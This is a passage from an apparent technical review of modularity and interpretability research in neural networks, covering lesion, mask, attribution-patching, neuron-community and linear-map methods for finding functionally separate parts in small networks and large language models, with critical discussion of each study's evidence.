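To find modules automatically, Soligo and colleagues started with the Louvain algorithm, which moves neurons between groups to raise the modularity score Q. On its own, it often split modules between layers or grouped inputs wrongly, because the baseline used to calculate Q includes connections that a layered network can't have. Their version leaves out the inputs at first and later adds each one to the group it connects to most strongly. It then merges neighbouring groups as long as this raises the sum of two scores.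 One is the share of each group's connection strength that stays inside it. The other is the agreement between the groups and a separate division based on correlated activity.

The final groups therefore depend partly on activity and are not purely structural clusters. Agreement with the activity-based division is also part of what the algorithm maximizes, so it can't serve as independent evidence of function. Interventions can. The researchers disabled each module by setting all its parameters to −50 and recorded the agent's actions over 10,000 episodes. In the three-dimensional environment, the results were:

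| Module disabled | Up or down | Left or right | Forward or back | Episodes won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 43% | 36% | 77% |
| Module 0 | 41% | 53% | 6% | 40% |
| Module 1 | 23% | 6% | 71% | 45% |
| Module 2 | 6% | 23% | 71% | 53% |

Disabling each module nearly eliminated movement along one axis. Because there were three axes, this result is more informative than the double dissociation Tanner and colleagues found between two possible answers. In the key environment, a strongly penalized network showed the same pattern with two modules. The separation was less complete under a weak penalty, where disabling the left-right module reduced left-right movements only from 50 to 28 percent of actions.

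But each module includes the output neurons for its axis, and large negative parameters in those neurons could suppress movement along that axis whatever the rest of the module computes. Reversing the signs of a module's parameters is more informative. When the researchers did this to module 1, the agent moved left or right on 97 percent of steps but won only 9 percent of episodes. The intact module evidently helped choose the correct direction and also made movement along the axis possible.

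Soligo and colleagues also report that disabling a module in the obstacle environments did not raise the failure rate per action, and conclude that the other modules could still make good decisions. With module 0 disabled, failures per action fell from about 9 to 2 percent, but episodes lasted about ten times as long, and the share that ended in failure rose from 23 to 60 percent. The low failure rate per action is therefore poor evidence that the other modules worked normally. The rise in failed episodes doesn't prove that they were damaged either, because an agent that can hardly move along one axis will often run out of time.

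At the penalty where modules appeared, average success fell by 11 to 13 percent in the obstacle environments, but by less than 1 percent in the key environment. The networks also had 89 to 97 percent fewer parameters than ordinary ones. So few connections remained that the researchers could see directly that a network trained to play Pong relied heavily on the position of its opponent's paddle. That paddle tracked the ball, so the network could have failed against an opponent that played differently. The researchers retrained the network without that input, and it still played well.

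The loss of connections may explain much of the modularity. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* penalized only the sizes of weights, with no groups or distances, in networks that learned five calculations at once. The paper scored how concentrated each weight's importance was on a single calculation. In the last hidden layer, the median score after training was 0.28 without the penalty and 0.88 with a strong one, while the first layer remained much less specialized. Soligo and colleagues also found that strong penalties isolated modules even without distances. Adding distances mainly improved the match between modules found from weights and groups found from activity.

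### From induced modules to ordinary networks

Clusters and functions may coincide in a trained network because redundancy, idle channels or the choice of inputs produced both. Training two networks on the same task, one with a penalty that encourages clustering and one without, comes closer to testing whether the wiring makes a difference. Golechha and colleagues used such a penalty to raise clusterability almost to its maximum and saw no clear gain in specialization, which is evidence that separation in a single weight matrix is not enough to make clusters specialize.

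The navigation result shows that a penalty can lead to modules with distinct, testable roles. It doesn't isolate the cause, because the penalty changed both the number and the arrangement of connections. The task was also unusually easy to divide, since a horizontal coordinate is useful mainly for horizontal movement.

Success with a penalty doesn't show what clusters do in ordinary networks, which aren't trained to keep groups apart. Before fine-tuning, Pythia-70m's clusterability with four groups was 0.24, slightly below the chance level of 0.25. With two groups, the CIFAR-10 network reached only 0.6, against 0.5 by chance. Training with a penalty produces a different network, often a much smaller one, that may solve the same task in a different way. Lesioning its modules shows how that network works, so a cluster found in an ordinary network still has to be tested separately.

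## Starting from a function and finding its neurons

Researchers who use lesions or feature visualization start with a group of neurons and look for its function. They can instead start with several tasks, find the weights or neurons that a trained network uses for each one, and check whether different tasks use separate groups. The function of a group found this way is already known, but researchers will miss any function they didn't think to test.

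### Masks over frozen weights

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, search for these groups one weight at a time. They train a network, freeze its weights, and then train a *mask* that keeps some of the weights and sets the rest to zero. Each weight $i$ gets a number $l_i$, and the mask keeps that weight with probability $1/(1+e^{-l_i})$, which starts at 0.9. At each step, the program draws a random mask, runs the masked network on one chosen task, and adjusts the numbers to reduce

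$$L_{\text{task}}+\alpha\sum_i l_i$$

The second term pushes every probability down, so a weight's probability stays above one half only if the weight is needed for the task. The final mask keeps these weights. To choose $\alpha$, the researchers train a mask on everything the network can do and raise $\alpha$ until accuracy starts to fall, then lower it slightly.

The mask can keep or remove a weight but can't rescale it, because rescaling might build a new function instead of finding an existing one. Removing weights still carries some of this risk, since earlier research had made untrained networks perform tasks only by masking their random weights. Csordás and colleagues therefore masked only half of a network's layers and left the others intact. In almost every case the two halves still worked together, which suggests masking had not changed the computation much. The exception was a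 large network trained on the double-addition task described below.

A mask for task A will usually fail at task B, but this is weak evidence that the two tasks use separate weights. Training the mask removes everything that A doesn't need, and losing a few critical weights may be enough to ruin B. A stricter check is the *inverted mask*, which removes the weights that the mask for A kept and restores all the others, so it amounts to a lesion of A's weights. Inverting the mask for B as well allows a test for a double dissociation.

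### The same operation twice, and two operations at once

In the *double-addition* task, a network receives four two-digit numbers and adds them in two pairs, keeping the last two digits of each sum. Each pair has its own inputs and outputs. In the *addition and multiplication* task, the network receives two numbers and a signal that specifies the operation, and both operations use the same inputs and outputs. The table shows the accuracy of a feedforward network and an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, after the weights for one of the two tasks are removed. Guessing would be right about 1 percent of the time.

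| Task 1 and task 2 | Network | Task 1's weights removed: task 1 | Task 1's weights removed: task 2 | Task 2's weights removed: task 1 | Task 2's weights removed: task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sum, second sum | Feedforward | 20% | 94% | 92% | 21% |
| First sum, second sum | LSTM | 2% | 100% | 99% | 2% |
| Addition, multiplication | Feedforward | 13% | 69% | 20% | 17% |
| Addition, multiplication | LSTM | 2% | 6% | 1% | 2% |

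The two sums show a clear double dissociation, although both weight groups perform the same operation. By contrast, removing the weights for either addition or multiplication mostly ruins the other too. Csordás and colleagues conclude that weight sharing depends more on where a task's inputs and outputs are than on what the task computes.

They still see some specialization between addition and multiplication, because the two masks share fewer weights in the hidden layers than in the input and output layers. This evidence is weaker than the inverted-mask results. Multiplication also used 3.8 times as many weights as addition, which limits how much the masks can overlap. This larger number of weights may also explain why removing multiplication's weights hurt addition so much in the feedforward network.

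They attribute the lack of reuse to the difficulty of bringing both pairs of numbers to one shared adder and sending each result to the right output. In an ordinary network, the weights that move information also transform it, and learning addition twice seems to be easier. A related experiment trained one network on a series of digit-recognition tasks that differed only in how the pixels were shuffled. The network could have reused its later layers completely by learning a new first layer to undo each shuffling. But as long as it had spare capacity, the tasks shared less than 20 percent of their weights.

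This means that two structural clusters can show a perfect double dissociation even if they are copies of one function. The clusters that responded to the left or right digit in the digit-sum task could be another example of this.

### What a mask can miss

The masks can reveal shared weights when they exist. Csordás and colleagues edited a double-addition network so that its hidden layers could not distinguish the two pairs, and the two masks then shared almost all their hidden weights. The masks are also stable. When the researchers trained two masks for the same pair of CIFAR-10 classes, 93 percent of the weights that appeared in at least one mask appeared in both.

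Redundancy is a bigger problem. In one version of the double-addition test, the researchers removed one pair's weights from only the hidden layers. The network was then about 90 percent accurate on both pairs, including the one whose weights had been removed, so the hidden layers apparently contained other weights that could perform the same task. A mask therefore finds one set of weights that is enough for a task, and the network may contain others.

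The researchers also looked for weights that serve a single class of image. They trained one mask on all ten CIFAR-10 classes and ten more that each left out a different class. Accuracy on the missing class fell by 40 to 60 percent in a small convolutional network and by almost 100 percent in ResNet-110, a much deeper network. Accuracy on the other classes barely changed. By contrast, when Hod and colleagues lesioned structural subclusters, the damage was spread more evenly across classes than when they lesioned random groups. Image classifiers may therefore contain class-specific weights that clustering doesn't separate, although the two studies used different networks.

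However, the training method favours this result. If the mask is trained on data with no dogs, "dog" is always a wrong answer, so training tends to remove weights that lead to it. The result shows that a network can lose one class with little effect on the others, but not that it normally uses separate parts to handle each class.

### Why clustering neurons can miss groups of weights

Csordás and colleagues argue that methods like Filan and colleagues' are wrong to cluster neurons, because the weights perform the computation and a neuron can do little more than carry the result. Two functions can therefore use the same neuron without sharing any weights.

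Suppose one hidden neuron, H, connects inputs I1 and I2 to outputs O1 and O2. Only one input is active at a time. We read the answer from O1 when I1 is active and from O2 when I2 is active. The first task uses the weights from I1 to H and from H to O1, and the second uses the other two. Masks would separate the weights into two groups with none in common. Clustering has to put H in one group, and lesioning H would ruin both tasks, so both methods would miss this division.

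This argument shows that a failed lesion test doesn't rule out separate functions at the level of weights, but not that neuron clusters are usually misleading. The paper's only link to clusters found from weights is indirect. Leaving out a class did roughly 30 to 40 percent more damage to that class in networks trained with dropout. Csordás and colleagues consider this consistent with Filan and colleagues' finding that dropout makes networks more clusterable.

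### Four kinds of task in large language models

Training a mask for every task would take a lot of compute in a model with tens of billions of weights. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) use a faster method to estimate each neuron's contribution. They studied six language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks. The tasks cover four domains that depend on different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning.

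Each task consists of pairs of prompts that differ slightly but have different answers. For example, "The keys on the table" requires "are" and "The key on the table" requires "is". The method, called *attribution patching*, gives neuron $i$ the score

$$(z_i^{\text{original}}-z_i^{\text{alternative}})\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_i}$$

where $z_i$ is the neuron's activation and $m$ is the model's preference for the original answer over the alternative. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 for "keys" and 1 for "key", and each extra unit of activation raises the preference for "are" by 0.2. Its score is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8. A neuron that detects the plural equally well but doesn't affect the verb scores 0, so the method combines what drives a neuron with what the neuron affects.

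For each task, Han and colleagues selected the highest-scoring 0.1 percent of neurons in the model's feedforward (MLP) layers, between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model. They measured the overlap between two tasks by dividing the number of neurons in both sets by the number in at least one. The average overlap was 12.9 percent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 percent for tasks in different domains. Grouping the tasks by overlap alone nearly recovered the four domains.

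For two sets of the same size, an overlap of 12.9 percent means that each set shares about 23 percent of its neurons with the other, and 3.0 percent means about 6 percent. Even tasks in the same domain therefore use mostly different top neurons. But 3.0 percent is still about 60 times the overlap of two random sets of this size, so the domains are far from completely separate.

They then tested the neurons causally. They took the top neurons for one task, replaced their activations while the model performed another task, and measured the loss of accuracy. On average, accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they came from different domains. The results for each domain were:

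| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within domain | Overlap across domains | Points lost within domain | Points lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The average of 25.9 points depends heavily on formal reasoning, which supplies 380 of the 580 ordered pairs of tasks within a domain. If each domain counted equally, the average would be about 19 points. Nine of the formal tasks are variants of simple arithmetic, such as the same sum in digits and in words, so it isn't surprising that they share neurons. The result for social reasoning was in the expected direction but not statistically significant.

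### How much the lesions show

The size of the losses also depends on the type of lesion. Han and colleagues used counterfactual replacement, giving each chosen neuron the activation it would have on the prompt with the opposite answer. In one of the six models, they repeated the test with zeros and with average activations:

| Domain | Opposite prompt's activations | Average activations | Zeros |
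|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

(The figures are percentage points of accuracy lost on other tasks in the same domain.)

When the neurons' values were replaced with zeros or averages, performance fell by two to four points on physical reasoning and by 0.6 or 0.7 points in other domains. Physical reasoning therefore suffered more under all three methods, but disabling the neurons did much less harm than giving them misleading values. The model can evidently manage most physical reasoning tasks without these neurons.

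The separation is also clearest among the highest-scoring neurons. With the top 5 percent of neurons instead of the top 0.1 percent, the overlap was 14.1 percent within domains and 10.2 percent across them, and the ratio between the two fell from 4.3 to 1.4. The ratio fell partly because larger sets overlap more by chance. Still, the results suggest that there are small groups of specialized neurons alongside neurons that many tasks share, with no sharp boundary between them.

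### Two controls for the prompts

Physical tasks mention objects and social tasks mention people and feelings, so they might use different neurons only because their words differ. Han and colleagues tested this by running the same analysis on GPT-2, which handles the language tasks well but fails at the reasoning ones. The ratio of overlap within domains to overlap across them was 2.7, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 in the large models. When they left out the language tasks, it fell to 1.6, barely distinguishable from chance. GPT-2 therefore separates language from everything else but hardly separates the three kinds of reasoning.

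This is evidence that the prompts alone don't produce the separation. It doesn't show that the ability to reason is the cause, because GPT-2 has only 124 million parameters and differs from the large models in many other ways.

The second control measured the similarity of the prompts directly, in four ways. The simplest compared word counts, and the most sophisticated used a model trained to judge whether sentences mean similar things. The researchers grouped the tasks by each measure and scored how well the groups matched the four domains, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Grouping by shared neurons scored 0.78, while grouping by prompt similarity scored between 0.04 and 0.39. Tasks in the same domain also shared more neurons than the similarity of their prompts predicted. This extra overlap was smallest after accounting for sentence meaning, so meaning probably explains some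 of the pattern.

Neither control accounts for tasks having similar answers. The method scores neurons at the last position before the answer, where some neurons may just make certain kinds of word more likely. Many of the formal tasks have numbers as answers, and most of the language tasks test the form of a word. Two arithmetic tasks could therefore share neurons that promote numbers without sharing any that calculate. Comparing arithmetic problems with factual questions that have numerical answers, such as dates, would help separate these two kinds of neuron.

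### Groups of neurons that recur across prompts

Han and colleagues still rely on people to define the tasks and domains. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) find the groups first and then work out their functions. They ran Llama-3.1-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model, on ten million prompts, mostly from web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts. For each prompt, they scored every MLP neuron by the size of its activation multiplied by its effect on the log probability of the most likely next word, and recorded the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer.

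They then built a graph in which an edge joins two neurons that are recorded on the same prompts unusually often. The edge's strength is a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the number of shared prompts exceeds the number expected by chance. For example, two neurons that are each recorded on 100,000 of the ten million prompts would share about 1,000 prompts by chance, with a standard deviation of about 32. If they actually share 10,000, the z-score is about 285.

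To divide the graph, they used the *Leiden algorithm*, a refinement of the Louvain algorithm that guarantees well-connected groups. It looks for the division that maximizes

$$\sum_{i<j}(A_{ij}-\gamma)\,\delta(g_i,g_j)$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the strength of the edge between neurons $i$ and $j$. As in the formula for Q, $\delta$ picks out pairs in the same group, but a fixed number $\gamma$ replaces the connection expected by chance. A group adds to the total only if the average strength over all its pairs is above $\gamma$, so a higher $\gamma$ gives smaller groups. Shilov and colleagues used six values of $\gamma$ and pooled the results. They call the groups *communities* and kept those with up to 128 neurons.

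### Six neurons that follow "an"

The tests used another ten million prompts and measured how much an intervention changed the model's prediction. The measure is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*,

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_w p(w)\ln\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

where $p(w)$ is the probability of next word $w$ in the intact model and $q(w)$ is its probability after the intervention. If nothing changes, the divergence is 0. If the intact model is certain of a word, the divergence is $-\ln q$ for that word. A divergence of 0.2 then means that the word's probability has dropped to 82 percent, and 0.7 means that it has dropped to 50 percent.

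One community contains six neurons in six different layers that make the model choose a word starting with a vowel after "an". Shilov and colleagues tested them on 8,000 prompts ending in "an". They set neurons to zero in those six layers only, and always kept four neurons that are active in so many predictions that they count as "always on":

| Intervention in the six layers | Median divergence |
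|---|---|
| Remove the six neurons | 4.99 |
| Keep only the six neurons and the four always-on neurons | 0.053 |
| Keep only the four always-on neurons | 3.15 |

If a model were certain of the next word, a divergence of 4.99 would mean that the word's probability had dropped below 1 percent, and a divergence of 0.053 would mean that it was still about 95 percent. The six neurons are therefore necessary for most of these predictions. They are also sufficient within their layers, because the model still makes the prediction without the other 86,006 MLP neurons there.

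Removing the six neurons also did more damage than removing them along with almost everything else in their layers. This may be because the remaining neurons push the model towards words that don't fit after "an", and the six normally outweigh them.

No single member of the community is essential. On 100 prompts that passed the tests, Shilov and colleagues kept only the community and the always-on neurons in the six layers, then removed every possible combination of the community's members. Removing any one left the average divergence at 0.06 or 0.07, even when it was the neuron that worked best alone. Removing that neuron and one other raised the divergence to 0.65, and removing a third raised it to 2.20. They call this "redundant voting". Lesions of single neurons would miss such a function, but a lesion of the whole group reveals it. Other communities are less redundant. In one that copies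 a name from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

### What "explained" means

Shilov and colleagues report that their communities explain 10.3 percent of the test prompts. A prompt counts as explained if some community passes three tests in at least one layer. Removing the community must cause a divergence of at least 0.7, and so must removing every MLP neuron in the tested layers except the always-on ones. Keeping only the community and the always-on neurons must leave a divergence of no more than 0.2.

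All other layers and the attention layers keep working during these tests. A prompt therefore counts as explained when a small group accounts for what one or more layers contribute to the prediction, even if the rest of the computation remains unexplained. Coverage is 8.7 percent if the same community has to account for at least four layers, and 3.3 percent for at least twelve.

Some of the 10.3 percent is also due to chance. When the researchers randomly swapped neurons between communities, keeping each community's size and layers the same, the shuffled groups still explained about 3 percent of prompts. A few neurons may have strong enough effects to pass the tests in almost any group. The real communities explained about three times as many prompts, so most of their coverage depends on which neurons are grouped together.

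Most of the functions are narrow. A language model classified 42 percent of 5,281 communities as completing common phrases such as "each other", and 20 percent as suppressing or promoting particular words. Only 4 percent were classified as retrieving or calculating something, including some for addition and multiplication. These functions are much more specific than "physical reasoning", and a task in one of Han and colleagues' domains might use many of these communities.

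The method examines only the last position in each prompt, so it misses computations spread over several words. At each value of $\gamma$, it also puts every neuron in just one community, even if the neuron takes part in several functions. A prompt without a community may therefore still depend on a group of neurons that the method failed to find.

### Two other meanings of "module"

Two further studies reach different conclusions about whether language models have localized skills, partly because they define modules differently.

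*Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (Bhandari, Chen and Gao, 2025) defines a module as one weight matrix in one layer. Each layer has seven modules, four in attention and three in the MLP. The researchers took 174 sets of multiple-choice questions and asked ChatGPT which cognitive skills each question required. They then pruned Llama models of about seven billion parameters separately for each question set and recorded how much of each matrix survived. A matrix is strongly linked to a skill if much of it survives pruning for question sets that often require that skill, and two matrices are strongly linked if they are linked to the same skills. The researchers used the Louvain algorithm to divide this graph of matrices into communities.

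The communities of matrices differed in their mix of skills. But when Bhandari and colleagues grouped the skills by the matrices they shared, the groups matched standard categories such as memory and social cognition no better than chance. They also tried fine-tuning only the community that matched a set of skills. This changed the weights more than fine-tuning the same number of random matrices did, but gave no clear advantage in accuracy, and fine-tuning the whole model worked best. They conclude that skills are spread widely across the model.

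This is compatible with Han and colleagues' findings, because a whole matrix is too coarse to reveal a group of 2,000 neurons. Han and colleagues found that the neurons for all four domains were concentrated in the same middle and late layers, so the same matrices would appear to serve every domain. The skill labels are another weakness, because the method gives similar links to skills that often occur in the same question sets, whether or not the model handles them in the same way.

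*Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a module as a set of neurons together with a set of texts on which those neurons are unusually active. The algorithm starts with a rough division into a chosen number of modules, then moves neurons and texts between them, one at a time, to maximize the product of two scores. One score is the average activity of each module's neurons on its own texts. The other is higher when the modules are similar in size, so that the algorithm doesn't produce one huge module and many tiny ones.

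In Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, the modules corresponded to recognizable subjects such as programming, mathematics and writing. With more modules, writing split into creative, formal and professional writing. A simple classifier identified a text's category with 82 percent accuracy from the average activity of 15 modules in the largest model, but it reached 79 percent with groups from ordinary k-means clustering.

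Yu and colleagues find localized skills, but their method builds in much of the separation. It assigns each neuron to exactly one module and searches for modules that are most active on their own texts, so it is unsurprising that the resulting modules show this pattern. Their main experiments don't lesion the modules. A neuron that is active on programming texts could be no help in writing code, or could help just as much with mathematics.

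Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) took a related approach in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, using a technique from brain imaging to find sets of MLP outputs that rise and fall together. Disabling certain sets, typically less than 2 percent of the outputs, significantly impaired the models. This shows that the sets are important, but not that they perform different functions.

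### Joint use is not connection

Shilov and colleagues and Filan and colleagues both represent neurons as nodes in a graph and use an algorithm to search for tightly linked groups. But an edge in Shilov and colleagues' graph means that two neurons mattered for the same predictions, and it contains no information about the weights between them. The same is true of the links between matrices in Bhandari and colleagues' graph and of the overlaps that Han and colleagues measured. These groups are not structural clusters, so finding that they have distinct functions doesn't show that structural clusters do.

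Two neurons can easily have a strong edge of one kind and a weak edge of the other. They may both respond to "an" and matter on the same prompts without either affecting the other. Or one may strongly suppress the other, so that the second is inactive whenever the first is active. The weight between them would be large, but they would rarely matter for the same prediction.

Csordás and colleagues, Han and colleagues, and Shilov and colleagues do not compare their groups with clusters found from the weights of the same networks. The "an" community would be a convenient group to compare first. MLP neurons in different layers of a transformer are connected through a shared stream, so one can estimate the direct connection between two of them by multiplying the earlier neuron's outgoing weights by the later neuron's incoming weights and summing the products. If the 15 pairs in the community had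 much stronger connections than random pairs of neurons from the same six layers, clustering by weights might have found the group without running the model.

The redundancy within the community is a reason to expect otherwise. If all six neurons promote words that start with a vowel, they may write similar signals to the stream without using one another's output. They would then have similar outgoing weights but weak connections between them. A method that groups neurons with similar connections, like Watanabe and colleagues', might still put them together, while one that looks for strong links between neurons in different layers, like Filan and colleagues', could miss them completely.

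## Whether single neurons are the right units to cluster

Almost every method described so far puts whole neurons into groups, so it can separate two functions only if they use different neurons. But two functions can be completely separate even when every neuron serves both, because each function can have its own *direction* in the layer's activity, meaning a fixed pattern of change across several neurons.

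### Two tasks in the same two neurons

Suppose a network performs two yes-or-no tasks at once. Let $a$ be 1 if the right answer to task A is yes and −1 if it is no, and let $b$ do the same for task B. The hidden layer has two neurons, H1 with an activation of $a+b$ and H2 with an activation of $a-b$. Task A reads the sum of the activations, which is $2a$, and task B reads the difference, which is $2b$. A positive number means yes, a negative number means no, and the network guesses if the number is zero. If all four combinations of answers are equally common, the accuracies are:

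| Intervention | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Set H1 to zero | 75% | 75% |
| Set H2 to zero | 75% | 75% |
| Remove the sum | 50% | 100% |
| Remove the difference | 100% | 50% |

With H1 at zero, the sum is $a-b$. This gives the right answer to task A when $a$ and $b$ differ, but it is zero when they match, so the network performs at chance on that half of the inputs. Task B is impaired in the same way, and lesioning H2 separates the tasks no better. We can instead remove the sum by subtracting half of it from each neuron, which leaves activations of $b$ and $-b$. The network then performs at chance on task A, but the difference is still $2b$, so task B is unaffected. Removing the difference impairs only task B, so the two directions show a perfect double dissociation.

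Clustering the weights fails too. Suppose input I1 supplies $a$, input I2 supplies $b$, and the neurons are linear. All eight weights have a size of 1, so dividing the graph into {I1, H1, O1} and {I2, H2, O2} gives a Q of 0. We could replace H1 and H2 with one neuron that computes only $a$ and another that computes only $b$. The outputs would stay the same, but the graph would split into two unconnected halves with a Q of 0.5, the maximum for two groups.

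This exchange is exact only for linear neurons. ReLU and similar activation functions act on each neuron separately, so mixing neurons before applying the function changes the result. Training may therefore favor aligning functions with individual neurons, and the choice of activation function could affect whether this happens.

### Clusters that depend on the activation function

In 2019, neuroscientists trained recurrent networks of 256 neurons on 20 short tasks like those used in animal experiments, such as pointing away from a stimulus or choosing the stronger of two. For each neuron and task, they calculated the *task variance*, which is how much the neuron's activity varies across the stimuli in that task. They then used k-means to group neurons with similar variances across the 20 tasks.

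Lesions confirmed that some of these groups had different functions. In one network, lesioning one group ruined a task in which the network had to judge one type of stimulus and ignore another, but spared the task with the two types reversed. Lesioning a second group had the opposite effect, and lesioning a third harmed all the decision tasks. The grouping used only activity, so these were not structural clusters. Neurons in the same group could have different incoming and outgoing weights, because they preferred different stimuli.

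The researchers then varied the training settings across 256 networks. The activation function affected the number of clusters more than any other setting. Most networks with ReLU or softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, had more than five clusters. About 80 percent of networks with tanh or rectified tanh, which level off for large inputs, had only two clusters, the fewest the clustering method allowed. The researchers could not explain the difference.

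### Looking for directions

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, argue that the tanh result shows only that single neurons are not specialized. They look for separate functions by applying a transformation $Q$ (a matrix, unrelated to the modularity score) to a layer's activations $h$:

$$z=Qh=[z_A,\;z_B,\;z_{\text{rest}}]$$

The block $z_A$ should contain what task A needs, $z_B$ what task B needs, and $z_{\text{rest}}$ everything else. They allow $Q$ three degrees of freedom:

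- **Separate neurons:** $Q$ can only reorder the neurons, so each block is a group of neurons.
- **Rotation:** $Q$ can turn the axes but must preserve lengths and angles. This is enough for the two-neuron example.
- **Bounded linear map:** $Q$ can also stretch and skew the activity. It must be invertible, with a limit on its *condition number*, the ratio of its greatest stretch to its smallest. A rotation has a condition number of 1.

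The third level matters when the directions for two tasks are not at right angles. If H1's activation were $a+b$ and H2's were $b$, the two signals would lie along directions 45 degrees apart, and no rotation could give each its own axis. Subtracting H2 from H1 would separate them, and this linear map has a condition number of about 2.6.

For recurrent networks, Saha and colleagues train $Q$ together with two linear readouts, $f_A$ and $f_B$, to minimize

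$$L_{\text{task}}(f_A(z_A),y_A)+L_{\text{task}}(f_B(z_B),y_B)+\lambda L_{\text{reg}}$$

where $y_A$ and $y_B$ are the correct outputs and $L_{\text{reg}}$ keeps $Q$ within the chosen level. The loss rewards each block for containing enough information to perform its task. It doesn't directly reward the network for failing when the block is missing.

The test does measure that failure. On 500 new trials per task, the program transforms the activity at every time step, sets one block to zero, transforms the result back and lets the network continue. Saha and colleagues summarize the effects with a *double-dissociation index*:

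$$\text{DDI}=\max\left(\min(\Delta_A^{\text{sel}},\Delta_B^{\text{sel}})-\max(\Delta_A^{\text{col}},\Delta_B^{\text{col}}),\;0\right)$$

Here $\Delta_A^{\text{sel}}$ is the fall in accuracy on task A after removing its own block, and $\Delta_A^{\text{col}}$ is the fall on task A after removing task B's block. The index compares the smaller intended effect with the larger unintended one, so a strong, selective effect from removing one block can't make up for a poor result from removing the other. In the two-neuron example, the index is 0 for single neurons and 0.5 for the sum and difference. It can't reach 1 in that example because guessing is right half the time.

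### Separation in networks without specialized neurons

Saha and colleagues trained recurrent networks on 11 of these tasks and compared two that have little in common. In one, the network had to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus. In the other, it had to report which of two stimuli was stronger. These are the double-dissociation indices:

| Level | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
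| Separate neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Bounded linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The first row assigns neurons to tasks by comparing their task variances. A trained search for a better assignment raised the tanh network's index only to 0.08. A response counted as correct if it was within 36 degrees of the target, so a random direction would be correct 20 percent of the time. Since the intact networks were more than 95 percent accurate, reducing each task to chance without harming the other would give an index of roughly 0.75 to 0.8. The softplus network came close to that range with a rotation, and the tanh network reached about 60 percent of it with a linear map.

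The tanh result means that a failed lesion test on groups of neurons is poor evidence that a network lacks separate functions. But in the softplus network, single neurons were already reasonable units to cluster, and a rotation improved the separation only modestly.

A second experiment needed the full linear map. Ten tanh networks received noisy evidence about motion and colour, along with a signal for which one to report. Groups of neurons and rotations gave indices near zero, however large the blocks were. Linear maps gave an average index of 0.28 with blocks of 15 dimensions out of 256, and larger blocks added little. Removing the blocks had these effects:

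| Block removed | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 87% |
| Motion | 51% | 84% |
| Colour | 85% | 56% |
| Everything else | 72% | 72% |

Removing the motion block reduced the network's accuracy at judging motion nearly to the 50% expected from guessing. Removing everything outside the two blocks lowered accuracy on both tasks by about 15 points. The two tasks therefore have separate parts but also depend on shared activity.

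Saha and colleagues also found the single direction that best predicted the motion evidence and the one that best predicted the colour evidence. Each explained about three quarters of the variation in its kind of evidence. Removing either one changed accuracy by less than half a point, so a direction can carry information about a task without being necessary for it.

### Content and style, grammar and meaning

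For image models, Saha and colleagues redrew photographs in the styles of different paintings. They trained a content block to give similar values to the same scene in different styles, and a style block to give similar values to different scenes in the same style. They tested both blocks on 100 new scenes in 100 new styles. For each image, they found its 99 nearest neighbours in each block and counted how many shared its style or its scene.

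In Swin-Base, an image transformer, separate groups of neurons barely distinguished style from content. Neighbours shared the image's style 1.1 times as often in the style block as in the content block, compared with 7.2 times with a rotation and 16.1 times with a linear map. The corresponding ratios for content were 1.0, 2.6 and 5.3. In VGG-16, one of the networks Hod and colleagues tested, using a linear map instead of neuron groups raised the style ratio from 2.1 to 11.1 and the content ratio from 0.9 to 3.8. ResNets were an exception, with ratios below 1.3 even for linear maps.

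Language models gave similar results for grammar and meaning. The test compared each sentence with paraphrases and with sentences that had the same grammatical structure but different words. In GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, two groups of neurons found the grammatical matches equally well. With a linear map, the meaning block ranked a grammatical match first about 5 percent as often as the grammar block did, and the grammar block ranked a paraphrase first about 21 percent as often as the meaning block did. Saha and colleagues note that the paraphrases often shared words, which makes them easier to match.

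These results rest mainly on retrieval, so they show where information is but not whether the models use it. The motion and colour directions showed that the information a model contains and the information it uses can differ greatly. Saha and colleagues suggest a suitable test, which is to remove the content block and check whether a model can no longer recognize objects but can still judge textures.

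### Could a flexible map separate anything?

Because Saha and colleagues train $Q$ to find separate blocks, a flexible enough map might create a separation that the network doesn't have. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove an extreme version of this in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. If the map between a network's internal states and the steps of an algorithm can be arbitrarily complex, then under fairly weak assumptions any network matches any algorithm. They also found perfect matches in language models with random weights, which couldn't perform the task. Saha and colleagues use only linear maps, which avoids this problem.

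A linear map with 256 dimensions can still fit accidental patterns in its training data. Testing on new trials guards against this, but the procedure favours the flexible levels in other ways. Each linear map starts from a trained rotation, and the program keeps the saved version that scores best on an approximate measure of selective damage. For the two unrelated tasks, the linear results are also the best from all the block sizes and condition-number settings the researchers tried.

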